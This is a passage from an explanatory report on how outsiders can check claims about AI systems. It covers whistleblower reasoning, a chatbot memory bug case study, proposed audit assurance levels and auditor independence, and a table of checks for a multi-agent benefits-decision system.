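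The assurance this gives depends heavily on how many people know the truth. Suppose each employee who knows that the figure is false has a 10 percent chance of reporting it, independently of the others. If 20 people know, the chance that at least one reports it is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88 percent. If only three know, it is 27 percent. An evaluator who initially saw a 10 percent chance that the figure was false, and then heard no reports, could lower that estimate to 1.3 percent with 20 people but only to 7.5 percent with three.

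Real employees don't decide independently whether to speak up. They have the same employer, often own shares in it, and may all fear legal action from it, so their silence is weaker evidence than these numbers imply. A company can also limit how many employees know about a lie. The scheme would work best against a large deliberate lie, such as hiding a model that takes 1,000 latent steps before each word, because many engineers would have to know about it.

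It does much less to catch honest mistakes. If the engineers have all overlooked that the loops share a cache, they will sincerely confirm the wrong figure, and nobody will have anything to report. It could help if an employee also ran Brown-Cohen and colleagues' depth program on the model's code while the evaluator watched but saw only the result. The evaluator would still have to trust that this was the code behind the product, but the check seems well worth doing because the company would reveal almost nothing secret.

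### Reading the code

Some mistakes go unnoticed by everyone in the company. Ikeda and Ishikawa (2026), in *Where the Evidence Lives*, describe Lita, a chatbot companion that they built and ran for about a month with nine colleagues. They designed Lita to remember facts, build up a picture of each user, and keep a record of how it was changing itself. When a new observation resembled an old one, the software was supposed to strengthen the old one.

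To compare two observations, the software split each into words at the spaces and looked for at least three words in common. The observations were in Japanese, which doesn't put spaces between words, so each one counted as a single word and no two ever matched. The software kept all 253 facts in its memory but discarded 74 percent of its 402 observations about users. It tended to keep a smaller share of observations about the users who talked to Lita most.

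Users couldn't detect the fault. On average they rated Lita's memory of past conversations at 67 percent of the scale and its understanding of their interests at 50 percent, though the mechanism meant to build up that understanding had never worked. They could ask for a list of what Lita remembered, but the list couldn't show which memories had been lost. They were more sceptical that Lita was changing through its conversations, and only one of the nine endorsed that idea. The developers found the fault about four months after the trial.

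This is one small system with one bug, but a benefits vendor could easily make the same kind of mistake. The statement "Each agent answers alone first" describes what the engineers meant to build. If a fault lets Agent 1's draft reach the others early, the vendor will publish a false statement in good faith, and someone will have to check the logs or the code to find the error.

Ikeda and Ishikawa give each statement one of three verdicts: supported, contradicted or unresolved. They count Lita's memory for facts as supported. They leave unresolved whether Lita understood its users, because the intended mechanism failed but some observations still reached the model. They also insist on a reason for every "unresolved" verdict. Disclosures would benefit from the same rule, because a claim nobody has checked calls for a different response than one with mixed evidence.

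Outsiders can't verify statements about training, such as a promise not to train on the chain of thought, from the finished code. Apollo Research, a safety lab, wants outside assessors to examine training runs, according to MINT Research. They could test intermediate versions of a model, review the training data and the model's responses during training, or read the developer's records of how it responded when something looked wrong. Those records matter most for the promise about the chain of thought, because a developer that keeps replacing bad-looking reasoning with nicer examples may have a sensible reason each time, yet end up with much the same model as one that trained against the chain of thought directly.

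### How much assurance an audit gives

"Independently audited" could describe a week of interviews or a year of inspections. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose four AI Assurance Levels so that readers can tell the difference.

| Level | What the auditors rely on | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Largely information from the company, mainly about a particular system | The best of current practice, and the proposed baseline |
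| AAL-2 | More non-public information, less of the company's word, and a wider look at risks across the company | A near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
| AAL-3 | Fewer assumptions still, across the company's systems, procedures and risks | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Enough evidence to rule out any deception that would matter to the result | Not yet feasible |

Auditors should get more access as the level and scope of the audit increase. This can include access to the model's internals, the training process, records of how the company uses its computing power, minutes and other governance records, and interviews with staff. The company might limit some of this access to a few auditors working on its premises. No audit today reaches a level that can rule out that a company has deceived its auditors about something important.

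Under this proposal, an audit report would state its scope, assurance level, conclusions, reasoning and recommendations. It would also list the assumptions it depends on, and would lapse when one of them stopped being true. For Version B, one such assumption might be that all five agents request the same fixed version of the model. The company's board, and sometimes a regulator, would get the full text, and the public would get a summary or a redacted version.

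Readers also need to know who the auditor is. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) grades independence from 0, for a system that reviews its own work, to 3, for an auditor whom a third party appoints and pays and whose access the company can't refuse. An outside firm that the company pays gets a 2. The paper also grades the evidence and covers whether the auditor's AI shares a model with the system under review. METR's investigation doesn't fit neatly into this scheme. METR took no fee, but it had only the access that OpenAI chose to give, worked mostly from OpenAI's records, and used one of the models under investigation as its AI reader.

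Auditors' financial dependence on the companies they audit will become a bigger problem as audits become compulsory. Illinois will require them for the largest developers from 2028. Miles Brundage, who leads AVERI, has suggested a rule that companies pay for audits but don't choose the auditor, according to MINT Research. That seems better than leaving auditors to compete for the companies' approval.

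Most of this is far too elaborate for a benefits agency. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) describes a method closer to an agency's scale. Assessors interview managers, developers, users and the people affected, then compare their answers with the data, the model and the test results. The researchers tried this on a company's tool for tagging documents and a public agency's tool for allocating housing help, and found problems specific to each. The evidence is early, since they were testing their own method, but an auditor would want to know if a vendor's engineer and a case handler describe the same system differently, as they may well do.

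### Auditing Version B

| Statement | Check that could expose it as false | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| The vote is right on 93 percent of claims | Settled claims from the agency's files, mixed in with live ones | The product |
| Only Agent 3 ran on a substitute model | The provider's records of all five requests, compared with the vendor's | Logs from two companies |
| Each agent answers alone first | A record of everything each agent had received before its first answer | Logs, and the code if they are unclear |
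| Nothing carries over from other claims | The code that stores and loads memory | Code |
| Depth is 1.9 times that of Gemma 3 27B | Separate interviews, a channel for whistleblowers, and a supervised run of the depth program | The developer's staff |
| The developer has not trained on the chain of thought | Records of each change during training and the reason for it | Training records |

The agency can arrange the first check alone and write the next three into its contract with the vendor. It has no contract with the model's developer, so for the last two it has to rely on someone else's audit or mark the statements they cover as unresolved. If it can do only one check, it should ask for the logs behind 100 letters from its own files, because without them it can't investigate any individual claim.
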